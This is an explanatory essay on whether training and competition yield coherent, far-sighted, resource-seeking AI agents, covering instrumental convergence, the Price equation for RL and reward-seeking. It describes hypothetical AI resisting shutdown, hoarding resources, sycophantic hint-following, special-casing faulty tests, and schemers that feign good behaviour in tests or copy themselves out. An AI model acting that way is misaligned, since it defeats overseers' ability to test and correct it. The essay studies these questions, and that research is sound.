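# Do training and market competition produce the agents that ideal-agent arguments assume?

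## The ideal agent and the proposal to replace it with selection

In economics and decision theory, an ideal agent, by assumption, has consistent preferences and beliefs and chooses the best available action according to them. Theorists don't have to believe that such an agent exists. Economists use it to model buyers and firms, and game theorists use it to model players, because its choices are easy to work out from its preferences and beliefs.

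Many arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence assume that a sufficiently capable AI system will approximate an ideal agent. An ideal agent with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, so on these arguments a sufficiently capable system will do both, whether or not its designers meant it to. The assumption is the weak point, because engineers do not stipulate the preferences of their systems. They train the systems, and companies then sell the ones that work. A common repair replaces the assumption with an appeal to training and competition. Both favour systems that perform well, so if the properties of an ideal agent improve performance, training and competition should tend to produce systems with those properties.

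Ideal-agent arguments rely mostly on three properties. An agent has coherent goals when its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. It has a long horizon when outcomes far in the future affect what it does now. It acquires resources when it gathers things like money, energy or computing power because they help it pursue its other goals. An agent can have some of these properties without the others. A chess engine may plan many moves ahead, but nothing after the game affects its choices, and a person with inconsistent preferences can still accumulate money.

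### The chess robot and the paperclips

The classic statement is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In the accompanying talk, whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets people switch it off has very low value by its own standard, and it will act to prevent that. More space, matter and energy would help it play more or better chess, so it will try to get them, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

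The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the point as the "instrumental convergence thesis": some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, better technology and resources. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep using more resources. Bostrom imagined an expected-utility maximizer whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could spend further resources checking repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check adds less expected utility than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility, it will keep checking.

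These arguments assume coherence and a long horizon. The paperclip maker keeps checking only because it weighs every tiny gain in probability by one consistent standard; a machine that stopped at "almost certainly 32" would need nothing more. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation begins with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future", and the chess robot resists the switch only if its current goal includes future games. Omohundro and Bostrom instead derive resource acquisition from these two assumptions. Omohundro's later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a system that maximizes expected utility will develop subgoals related to resources because having more of them usually makes better outcomes possible. This matters for the proposal to replace the ideal agent with selection. Selection might favour a habit of grabbing resources directly, or it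 might favour coherent, far-sighted goals that lead to the same behaviour, and evidence for one route is not evidence for the other.

Omohundro had already made part of the argument from selection. In the talk he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, spending time and energy without ending up anywhere they like better. Other people can profit from such a flaw, so economic life pushes its participants towards rationality. He thought natural selection does the same where one species can exploit another's irrational behaviour. But he noted that competitors put pressure only on the flaws they currently exploit, so he relied on self-improvement to explain how an agent would become fully rational. An AI that could examine and rewrite itself would look for every possible vulnerability and remove those it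 could fix without using too many resources. This step assumes a system that already has goals and takes care to protect them, so it cannot explain how the first such system comes about. Bostrom was more cautious about competitive pressure. He pointed out that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and may save effort, if it declines to bet or does not expect to meet a "savvy bookie", someone clever enough to arrange a set of bets that it is sure to lose.

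### What a theorem about ideal agents leaves open

Behind both arguments stands a result that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a compact statement. Take a finite set of outcomes. A lottery is an assignment of probabilities to those outcomes, and the agent has preferences between lotteries. Suppose the preferences satisfy four axioms:

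- completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity: its preferences do not run in a circle;
- continuity: a small change in the probabilities does not abruptly reverse a preference;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

Then there is a function u, giving each outcome a number called its utility, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

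Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where the sums run over all outcomes ω. In words, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Take a delivery robot for which a parcel on time is worth 1, a late parcel 0.4 and a lost parcel 0. A risky route that gives an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of losing the parcel has expected utility 0.8. A safe route that gives even odds of on time and late has 0.7, so the robot takes the risky one. If a late parcel were worth 0.8, the safe route would win with 0.9.

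The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and it does not establish which real systems do. It also does not show that agents that violate the axioms lose resources. That claim comes from related arguments about circular trades and rigged bets, and even if it is true, a system can remain open to exploitation. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, objects that the theorem does not imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer, and that real agents can only approximate one. Levine adds that the approximation may be rough because exact updating of beliefs takes a great deal of computation, as does searching every possible course of events, since the number of courses grows exponentially.

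A second gap is that maximizing a utility function may imply little about how a system behaves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites several writers who point out that even an "agent" that does nothing maximizes a utility function. The function only has to assign 1 to every course of events in which the agent does nothing and 0 to all others. Predicting that a system will guard its off-switch requires knowing that its utility function ranks outcomes in the world, including later ones, and the four axioms do not establish that.

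### Wentworth's proposal

Something has to connect the theorem to real systems, and selection is the obvious candidate. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends a version of this idea against the researcher Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), from the research group AI Impacts, concludes that the arguments do not imply that advanced AI must be coherent, but that they suggest a non-zero pressure toward coherence, at least for systems that are slightly goal-directed to begin with. A stronger pressure, such as the need to limit computation, can outweigh it.

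In September of the same year, the alignment researcher John Wentworth turned the idea into a research programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021). He asked what parts an agent has, what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical system that embodies them. He proposed to answer these questions by proving theorems about what natural selection, machine-learning training or economic profitability will favour in some broad class of environments. The theorems need not mention selection. Coherence theorems, for instance, show that any strategy no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. (One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some.) Wentworth reads this as a claim about selection because a dominated strategy has a better alternative, and all else equal we should expect a selection process to favour that alternative.

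*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction to the programme, gives the example of a designer who tests two floor-cleaning robots. The first rates a room cleanest with polish until it has applied the polish, and then rates it cleanest without, so it spends the day putting polish on and taking it off. The second polishes the floor and moves to the next room. The designer scraps the first. After enough rounds of this, the surviving robots have steadier goals, even though nobody programmed them to satisfy a theorem.

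The same introduction says that a coherence theorem applies only if there is a resource that can be measured and exchanged, and the environment favours agents by how much of it they get. Actions must also be bets, in which the agent gives up some of the resource now for a return that depends on how the world turns out. Wentworth thinks the existing coherence theorems fail for real agents, especially humans, mainly because of their implicit assumptions, and he expects that researchers can find better ones. Shah, commenting on Wentworth's post, said that he had never opposed such work. His point had been that coherence arguments are not enough on their own and need some further assumption, such as a money-like resource that the agent does not value for its own sake.

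Coherence theorems are also limited because they show only that an agent behaves *as if* it had a utility function, which doesn't determine its internal structure. A selection theorem, in the strict sense, proves that any system performing well enough on some class of tasks must have a certain internal structure. Researchers are still producing such theorems. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent with low average regret on certain families of prediction tasks must keep a predictive internal state. Regret is the gap between a system's performance and the best possible performance on the same task. Most selection theorems of this strict kind concern world models, meaning information from which one can predict the effects of actions.

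### How training selects

For AI systems, the first selection process that matters is training, and describing it requires a few terms. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. The rule may involve chance, in which case it gives each possible action a probability. In a modern system, a neural network implements the policy, and the network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A reward is a number that the training software assigns to the system's behaviour, using either a formula or the verdict of a human or automated grader. An episode is a stretch of activity that ends with a reward.

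Reinforcement learning combines these. The system acts for an episode, and the software computes the reward and adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to high reward more probable and actions that led to low reward less probable. In this adjustment, called a gradient update, the software estimates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the expected reward, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that raises it. Training repeats this many times.

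A selection process is any process that makes some systems or behaviours more common because of how they perform. It does not require a population of rival robots, since a gradient update selects among the behaviours of a single network. A market selects among whole products, when buyers abandon a robot that costs too much to run and its maker discontinues it.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the repair becomes an argument that one can check. Let P be any property, such as coherence. The selection argument is the inference from "this process rewards performance" to "its products will have P", and it needs four premises:

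1. The process ranks systems by their performance on its tasks.
2. P raises performance on those tasks.
3. The process can reach systems that have P, and no cheaper substitute does as well.
4. P persists outside those tasks.

The delivery robot from earlier carries parcels around a hospital, and its trainers want it to save battery. It earns ten points for each parcel and loses one for each percent of charge it uses. For one parcel, a route that uses six percent scores 4 and a route that uses four percent scores 6, so updates will favour the second. P stands for planning, in which the robot compares the available routes before it sets off and picks the one that will use the least charge.

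The first premise is less safe than it looks, because the score tracks the charge that the robot's gauge records. If the gauge reads high whenever the robot stands on a slope, training will partly favour robots that stop on slopes. Whether the second premise holds depends on the building. Comparing routes saves charge where doors close and corridors fill up unpredictably, but a robot that repeats a single trip has nothing to compare, and the computing itself drains the battery.

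The third premise has two parts. The first is that small updates can lead to planning, which requires a path from a robot that does not plan to one that does, along which the score keeps rising. Wentworth stressed this in his follow-up post, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021): natural selection cannot reach a design, however good, if everything near it does badly, and the same goes for the gradient methods of machine learning. The second part concerns simpler substitutes. In a hospital with a fixed layout, a memorized list of turns will score as well as planning, but varied environments favor planning. Wentworth relays an argument from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* that whatever training settles in advance has to work across the whole range of environments, while a system that works out its choices on the spot can use what it has just observed. The more the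 hospital changes from day to day, the longer the memorized list would have to be, and the greater the advantage of planning.

Suppose the robot has instead learned to follow blue floors, because the blue corridors in this hospital happen to be the flat ones. It saves charge throughout training, but in a building where the blue corridors slope upward, it would drain its battery on the ramps. The fourth premise fails here, and the training scores did not show it. Levine notes that systems trained on a reward often do not take it as their own objective, especially when they are used in conditions that differ from training.

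The robot can also illustrate the ideal agent's three properties. If it prefers the lift to the ramp, the ramp to the long corridor and the long corridor to the lift, it may go round in circles like Omohundro's traveller, and the wasted battery charge will lower its score. This happens only if it faces those choices one after another on its rounds. Otherwise the inconsistency doesn't lower its score, and no update removes it. As for horizon, if each episode ends when the robot returns to its dock, and the trainers carry nothing over to the next day, no reward depends on the next day's deliveries, and it is unclear what in the training would make the robot care about them.

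Whether training favors acquiring resources depends on how the trainers score the agents. Suppose several robots share one charger. A robot that occupies it for hours starts every trip full and delivers more parcels, and if the trainers deduct only the charge it uses, hoarding raises its score. If they scored the whole fleet together, hoarding would strand the other robots and lower the total. Theorems about power-seeking concern how general the advantage of holding resources is across different goals, which bears on the second premise. They do not settle whether training can produce a robot that hoards, or whether that robot would still hoard if moved to a building with a charger on every floor.

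## How selection changes a system's traits

The hospital robot can earn the same score by following a memorized list of turns as by comparing routes. Training changes the network's inner workings, but the score can favour one inner process over another only when they produce different results. So anyone who claims that training selects for planning, coherence or a long horizon has to show that the property affects something the software scores.

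A property's usefulness only partly determines how fast it spreads. Biologists have an exact method for calculating this speed, and researchers have recently applied it to AI training.

### The Price equation

George Price published his equation in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the same equation for language models undergoing reinforcement learning. Their population is all the outputs a model might produce, each paired with the prompt it answers, and the probability of an output takes the place of the frequency of a gene.

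Let x be one such output, p(x) its probability before an update and p′(x) its probability after it. Let s(x) be a score for some trait, for instance 1 if the output has the trait and 0 if it does not. The average level of the trait before the update is

T = Σ p(x)s(x).

The weight w(x) = p′(x)/p(x) measures how the update changes the probability of x, so an output that becomes twice as likely has a weight of 2. Averaged over the old probabilities, the weights come to exactly 1, because Σ p(x)w(x) is just Σ p′(x), and the new probabilities add up to 1. (This assumes that the update gives no probability to outputs that had none before.)

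Suppose first that each output keeps its trait score. The new average is Σ p′(x)s(x) = Σ p(x)w(x)s(x), which is the average of w times s under the old probabilities. The change in the trait is therefore the average of w times s minus the average of s. Since the average of w is 1, the average of s equals the average of w times the average of s, so the change is the covariance of w and s: the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the outputs with more of the trait are the ones that gain probability.

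If the trait score of an output changes as well, by Δs(x), the new average also includes the average of w times Δs. Writing E for an average over the old probabilities, the full equation is

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs].

The covariance is the selection term, and the remainder is the transmission term.

Suppose that before an update, the delivery robot compares routes on 20% of its trips. Those trips score better than the rest, so the update multiplies their probability by 1.5 and the probability of all other trips by 0.875.

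| Trips | Share before | Weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot compares routes | 20% | 1.5 | 30% |
| Robot does not compare routes | 80% | 0.875 | 70% |

The average of w times s is 0.2 × 1.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.875 × 0 = 0.3. Subtracting the old average of s, 0.2, gives a covariance of 0.1, which equals the rise from 20% to 30%.

Suppose the same update also makes the robot memorize a few good routes, so that it relies on memory for a tenth of the trips it used to plan. The trips look the same from outside. The average trait score of the trips it used to plan falls from 1 to 0.9, the transmission term is 0.2 × 1.5 × (−0.1) = −0.03, and planning rises only to 27%.

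Soubki and colleagues point out that the transmission term is zero for any trait that one can read off the output. An answer that goes along with whatever the user suggests is sycophantic whichever version of the model wrote it. Coherence and a long horizon are harder cases because they are properties of the whole system, and a single output rarely shows whether the system has them. Selection can make far-sighted behaviour more common while the process behind it changes.

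For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the selection term takes a simpler form. If p is the share of outputs with the trait, and w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of outputs with and without it, then

Cov(w, s) = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀).

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.625, again 0.1. With the same difference in weights, a trait present in 1% of outputs would gain only about 0.6 percentage points, because so few outputs have it to begin with.

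The equation holds for any update, so it does not explain where the weights come from. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives them for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. There, a response's probability changes by the learning rate times its current probability times a term that works like biological fitness, plus random noise. The fitness term adds up the results of all the responses in training, each counted according to how strongly an update on it also changes the probability of the response in question. Biologists call this pattern replicator dynamics, in which variants grow in proportion to how common they already are and how well they do.

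### Traits that hitchhike

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Tamer foxes tended to have floppier ears, and in the Price equation, selection raises a trait's average when the trait covaries positively with reproduction, whatever causes the covariance.

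Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker. The reward does not explicitly target it, but it becomes more or less common as training shifts probability toward or away from outputs that have it. Their opening example, the long-tailed widowbird, fits this definition less well. In the experiment they cite, a biologist glued extra feathers to the tails of some males, and those males had more mating success, so the tail itself contributed to that success.

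Their first test was a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. The policy was a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, all equally likely at the start. Each action had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and some actions also had a certain trait. The reward depended on quality alone, but the researchers varied whether the trait was more common among good actions, less common among them, or unrelated to quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated, although the reward rule was the same in every run.

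They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. In all but one set of runs, each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the four options. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model earned a reward for the correct letter and nothing for agreeing with the suggestion. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model 512 questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and compared how often it chose a particular wrong option when that option was the suggestion and when another was.

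After 100 updates, the models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint made almost no difference for the models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time.

The threshold makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess. A hint that is right half the time doubles the score of a model that can't do the sum. Following the hint therefore helped models earn reward during training, which makes this case look more like the robot that learned to follow blue floors than like the foxes' ears. The experiment rewarded exactly the right thing, a correct answer, and training still produced models that would give almost any wrong answer someone suggested.

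At the end of training, the change the researchers calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the change they measured directly. Close agreement was expected, because the equation is an identity and its weights come from comparing the model before and after each update. Only sampling error or a mistake in the procedure could have produced a mismatch. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting device that cannot forecast a training run. The informative result is that rewarding only correctness gave hint-following such a large covariance.

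They also tracked 15 features inside a two-billion-parameter model while it trained on arithmetic word problems, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. The features associated with correct answers at the start generally rose, and those associated with wrong answers generally fell. Most of this happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. So selection on answers can change how much a network uses some of its internal features. But the researchers had frozen the layers in which they measured the features, to keep the transmission term at zero, and they acknowledge that freezing layers may be impractical in realistic training. When the whole network can change, a feature may come to mean something else, and the covariance alone is not enough to detect the change.

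### Why varied training matters

The Price equation gives the total effect of an update on a trait, but it does not separate the pressures that make up the total. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for separating them, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team checked it on a range of training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a system acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

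Some rough arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose the trainers can run 1,000 rounds of practice. If they run them all in one hospital, a memorized map of that hospital and a general skill at comparing routes can each get up to 1,000 rounds. If they spread the rounds evenly over 100 hospitals, each map gets ten. Suppose a round of comparing routes in one hospital helps in any other hospital a tenth as much as a round there would. Then the general skill has the equivalent of 10 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 rounds in each hospital. Variety slows the learning of both, but it slows the map about ten times as much.

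*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, works through a toy model of this kind. On each attempt at a task, the system either reasons about how to get reward or simply does the task. Each approach has its own skill, meaning the average reward it earns. As in replicator dynamics, the more successful approach becomes more common. But skill also improves with practice, and how much practice each approach gets depends on how often the system uses it.

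On a single task, reward-seeking can win either by starting out more skilled and keeping its lead because direct skill improves too slowly, or by starting level and improving much faster. With more tasks, the outcome also depends on transfer, meaning how far an update on one task changes behaviour on another. If skill at reward-seeking transfers especially well, adding enough tasks will usually make the system reward-seeking, even if reward-seeking would have lost on one task alone. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) restates the framework more generally. In its version, a highly rewarded behaviour becomes more skilled and strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of rival motives, and both effects spread to other kinds of task according to how similar they are.

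In the model, when reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill, each tenfold cut in its starting probability raises the number of environments it needs to dominate by roughly the same factor. This pattern held in simulations where the environments differed and transfer was stronger between similar ones. Those simulations assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skill, and most of the argument depends on these two assumptions.

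The post's author acknowledges this and calls several other assumptions strong and unrealistic. For example, the model sorts every attempt into one of two categories, and getting better at the task directly does nothing for the reward-seeking approach. In the comments, a reader objected that the model leaves out the training that skills require. If reasoning about the grader mostly draws on skill at the task itself, there is little benefit in training that reasoning instead of the task skill. A robot that knows exactly how its trips are scored still needs to be able to find the ward. Another point in the comments is that arithmetic probably generalizes well without being reward-seeking.

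I think that last point matters more for ideal agents than the rest of the exchange does.

Training in varied environments favours traits that help in all of them, including planning, arithmetic and an accurate picture of how buildings are laid out. This supports the claim that training selects for general abilities, but gives much less support to the claim that it selects for any particular goal.

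Varied training also need not produce a single general strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* sorts the results of training that switches between objectives into generalists, policies that depend on the environment, and strategies that keep replacing one another. The outcome depends on how easily the system can tell the environments apart and how much pressure there is to reuse the same circuitry. For example, a robot that recognizes each hospital by the colour of its doors can store a separate list of turns for each one if it has enough memory.

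### Three limits on selection

**A trait that never appears in training cannot spread.** In the tabular simulation, a trait that no action has stays absent, however much reward it would have received. A language model gives almost every possible output at least a tiny probability, so in practice a trait can spread only if it turns up often enough for training to reward it. Each arithmetic run covered 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers per question, or 12,800 answers in all. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 per answer would appear about once in such a run, and one with a probability of one in a million would most likely not appear at all. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that, similarly, what a system tries during training determines which motives the reward can evaluate.

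*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents had to open chests. A familiar tool, the key, usually worked, but the agents had to switch to something else when it did not. When switching was rewarded often enough, training moved the agents towards the better decision and, on new problems, closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the untrained policy and the best possible one. Training strengthened the agents' existing habit when the need to switch was rare, and they did worse than with no reinforcement learning.

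This limit is somewhat weaker for neural networks. In a table, an update on one prompt doesn't affect the others, but in a network it also changes similar responses, which is why the fitness term in *All Work And No Play* adds up the results of many responses. A robot that has never compared five routes may have compared two, and rewarding it for that can make it more likely to compare five.

**Selection doesn't distinguish between traits that perform equally well.** Soubki and colleagues used GRPO, a training method that compares each response with the others to the same prompt and favours those that beat the group's average. If all eight answers to a question are right, or all eight are wrong, the update from that question is zero. There is therefore no selection on tasks that the system always or never solves. Selection also doesn't favour either of two ways of succeeding equally often,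 which is why different motives can earn the same reward.

Traits that don't affect reward can still change. Training uses a limited sample of outputs, so by chance some traits will look better than they are. Of the internal features Soubki and colleagues tracked, those with no initial link to reward stayed near their starting level overall, but some rose or fell for a while. Biologists call the equivalent process in small populations genetic drift.

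**When selection is weak, a system's final traits depend heavily on its starting traits.** In a language model, pretraining on a huge amount of text supplies the behaviours that reinforcement learning then selects among. Each update multiplies the odds of a trait by w₁/w₀. In the robot example, that ratio is 1.5/0.875, or about 1.71, which moves the odds from 20:80 to 30:70. At that rate, a trait that starts in 1% of outputs would pass 50% after nine updates. With a ratio of 1.01, it would take more than 460 updates, and after 100 the trait would still be in fewer than 3% of outputs.

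The ratio does not stay fixed either. In *Physics of RL*, the approach that a system uses more often gets more practice, so an early lead can grow into an advantage in skill, even if the rival approach was not bound to fall behind. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics and examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it becomes. The chest experiments are a small example, since the key was already the favourite.

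This makes it harder to tell from a finished system which traits training selected for. If a trained model plans well ahead, training may have favoured planning, or the model may have learned it from text written by people who plan and kept it because nothing in training selected against it. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning would help distinguish these explanations, as would changing the reward between otherwise identical runs, as Soubki and colleagues did with the accuracy of the hints.

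## Motives that earn the same reward

The standard example comes from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so running to the right earned the same reward as going for the coin, and the agent learned to run to the right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite this case alongside a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray. Both systems gave the right outputs throughout training, so no one could tell from their scores what they were tracking.

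Moving the coin around during training would fix the problem, because running right would then earn less. But this kind of fix requires tasks on which the two motives score differently. Højmark and colleagues study the motive of doing whatever the grader is likely to reward, for which trainers may find no such task. A system with this motive scores at least as well as one that does what its developers want, as long as it predicts its grader correctly.

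### A causal graph for motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to work out which motives training favours. Their behavioral selection model (2025) treats a system's behaviour as the combined result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the network that affect its actions, often only in particular circumstances. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for rubbish whenever it sees some in the middle of its view. A pattern's influence is how much the system's actions would change without it, and training raises or lowers that influence. A motivation is a pattern that favours whichever actions it predicts will lead to a particular outcome. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the network contains anything like a human wish.

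This vocabulary alone doesn't rule out any system, because one can describe any system as having a separate motivation for each situation, aimed at whatever the system does there. The same trick made it possible to describe the agent that does nothing as a utility maximizer. The model's predictions come instead from its causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

For an agent that learns to write code, the graph begins with the agent's actions, which affect how many tests the code passes and what score it gets from a reward model, a second network that grades answers. The reward is the sum of the two. It affects how much influence the pattern behind those actions will have in the finished system, which in turn affects everything the system later brings about. We can predict whether training favours a motive by finding the motive's aim on the graph and asking whether pursuing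 that aim would raise the reward.

Suppose an exercise has ten tests worth a point each, and the reward model adds up to five points. One test wrongly fails correct code, but the agent can pass it by writing a special case for its input. An agent that only wants to give the user correct code gets 14. An agent that wants reward writes the special case and gets 15. So does an agent that wants there to be many paperclips in thirty years and expects to make more if it gets through training with its goal intact. An agent with two habits, making tests pass and writing code in the style the reward model scores highly, also gets 15 without any plan.

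In the model's terms, the three agents that score 15 are maximally fit, but they would behave differently after training.

**Fitness-seekers** pursue selection itself or something just upstream of it on the graph. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker. Another kind, the influence-seeker, aims directly at keeping its influence. Developers could distinguish the two by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour. The reward-seeker would accept, even though the developers would then try to train the tendency away. The influence-seeker would decline because accepting would expose it.

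**Schemers** pursue a consequence of being selected, such as the paperclips. They do what training rewards because they need influence later. As Bostrom argued, long-term power helps with almost any long-term goal, so schemers' behaviour in use is fairly predictable even when their goals are not. They may not be maximally fit, because some of their opportunities conflict with being selected. For instance, a schemer might advance its goal more by copying itself out of its developers' computers.

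**Mixtures of narrow habits**, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges, can earn the reward in each setting with a different habit. Each habit has to earn reward only where it operates, so it may concern actions rather than outcomes, as "leave the test files alone" does. A system made of such habits might behave after training much as it did during training. Other mixtures include goals that would lead the system to seize power if it got the chance.

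The agent that wanted to give the user correct code lost a point because of the faulty test. Training with a flawed reward therefore works against the motive the developers intended. The developers can repair the test. They can also tell the system during training that special cases are acceptable, so that an agent that follows instructions earns the fifteenth point too.

Of these motives, only the schemer's is close to the ideal agent's, because its goal is about outcomes later than anything the reward covers. The reward gives it no advantage over the two habits. The third premise of the selection argument therefore fails, because a less demanding substitute does as well.

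### What decides among fit motives

Mallen and Shlegeris compare the rest of the prediction to Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it on evidence. Here fitness acts as the evidence, and the prior covers everything else that makes a motive more or less likely. We should then expect a motive drawn at random from the updated distribution, which need not be the fittest. They offer this only as an analogy, because enough training overwhelms some of the influences in the prior but not others.

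The most obvious prior over a model's motives comes from pretraining. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Pretraining text may also make the motive that developers intend more likely, if it describes that motive clearly and often.

A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. But a schemer needs more computation than a reward-seeker, because it has to reason from its distant goal back to the task in front of it. A system that runs on habits needs even less than a reward-seeker. A schemer that only pursues reward during training may also lose the machinery for doing anything else, and so become a reward-seeker.

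The best-known argument for expecting schemers, the counting argument, is that very many long-term goals would lead a system to scheme, while only a few motives count as seeking reward or following instructions. A system that does well in training is therefore supposed to be more likely to be a schemer. But the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which weakens the argument. One could split "wants reward" into thousands of variants, according to what the system takes reward to be. The argument also doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce each goal.

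Varied training favours general motives over narrow habits. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, and then one habit for each kind could be enough.

Developers also test systems before release and change the training if they dislike the results. This works against reward-seekers, which would accept a high reward for harmful behaviour during a test and so be caught. It works less well against schemers, which want to be released and so have reason to behave well in tests. Careless testing could therefore select for competent schemers.

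The graph leaves out the order of events. A system that tries a cheat early and is penalized a few times may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned reward later. Mallen and Shlegeris think this kind of history is somewhat plausible, and that if it is common, their model will not help much in predicting motives.

### Reward as a target

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, rather than being a prize the network receives. A robot that earns reward for picking up rubbish becomes more inclined to pick up rubbish, and it can do so without any concept of reward. Turner was responding to well-known writers on AI risk who had forecast that systems trained by reinforcement learning would try to maximize their reward, and who seemed to treat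 this as true by definition.

In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a post by one of the researchers on the Højmark study, describes this as an example of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The agent was not seeking reward, because it didn't know that reward existed.

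The usual answer accepts Turner's account of the mechanism. If training strengthens whatever computations lead to reward, it could strengthen one that works out what the grader will reward and recommends doing that. The boat couldn't have had such a computation, but a language model has learned about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning from its training text, and satisfying the grader earns reward on almost any task that has one. Turner's argument therefore shows that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but leaves open how likely it is in a system that knows how people train it.

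Reward hacking can't show whether a model is seeking reward, because either can occur without the other. Meinke, for example, describes a model that could write code to fool the tests but reasons that a grader would probably notice, so it solves the problem properly. A model's written reasoning is somewhat better evidence. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often has no clear connection to what it then does. The researchers therefore asked whether the model would act differently if its beliefs about its grader changed.

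### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt didn't work well. Capable models sometimes treated the statement as a trap, and one chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that. So Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages written as if some claim were true. The documents described what various parties preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

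The researchers first taught the model one party's preference at a time, which also failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that adopts the grader's preferred style may do so only because it assumes that users like that style too.

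The solution was to put two parties in conflict and train two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature f and the developer prefers its opposite. The second copy's documents reverse the two. The grader gap is

R(grader prefers f, developer prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, developer prefers f),

where R is the share of answers that show f. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always sides with the developer has a gap of −100. If it ignores both, the gap is zero.

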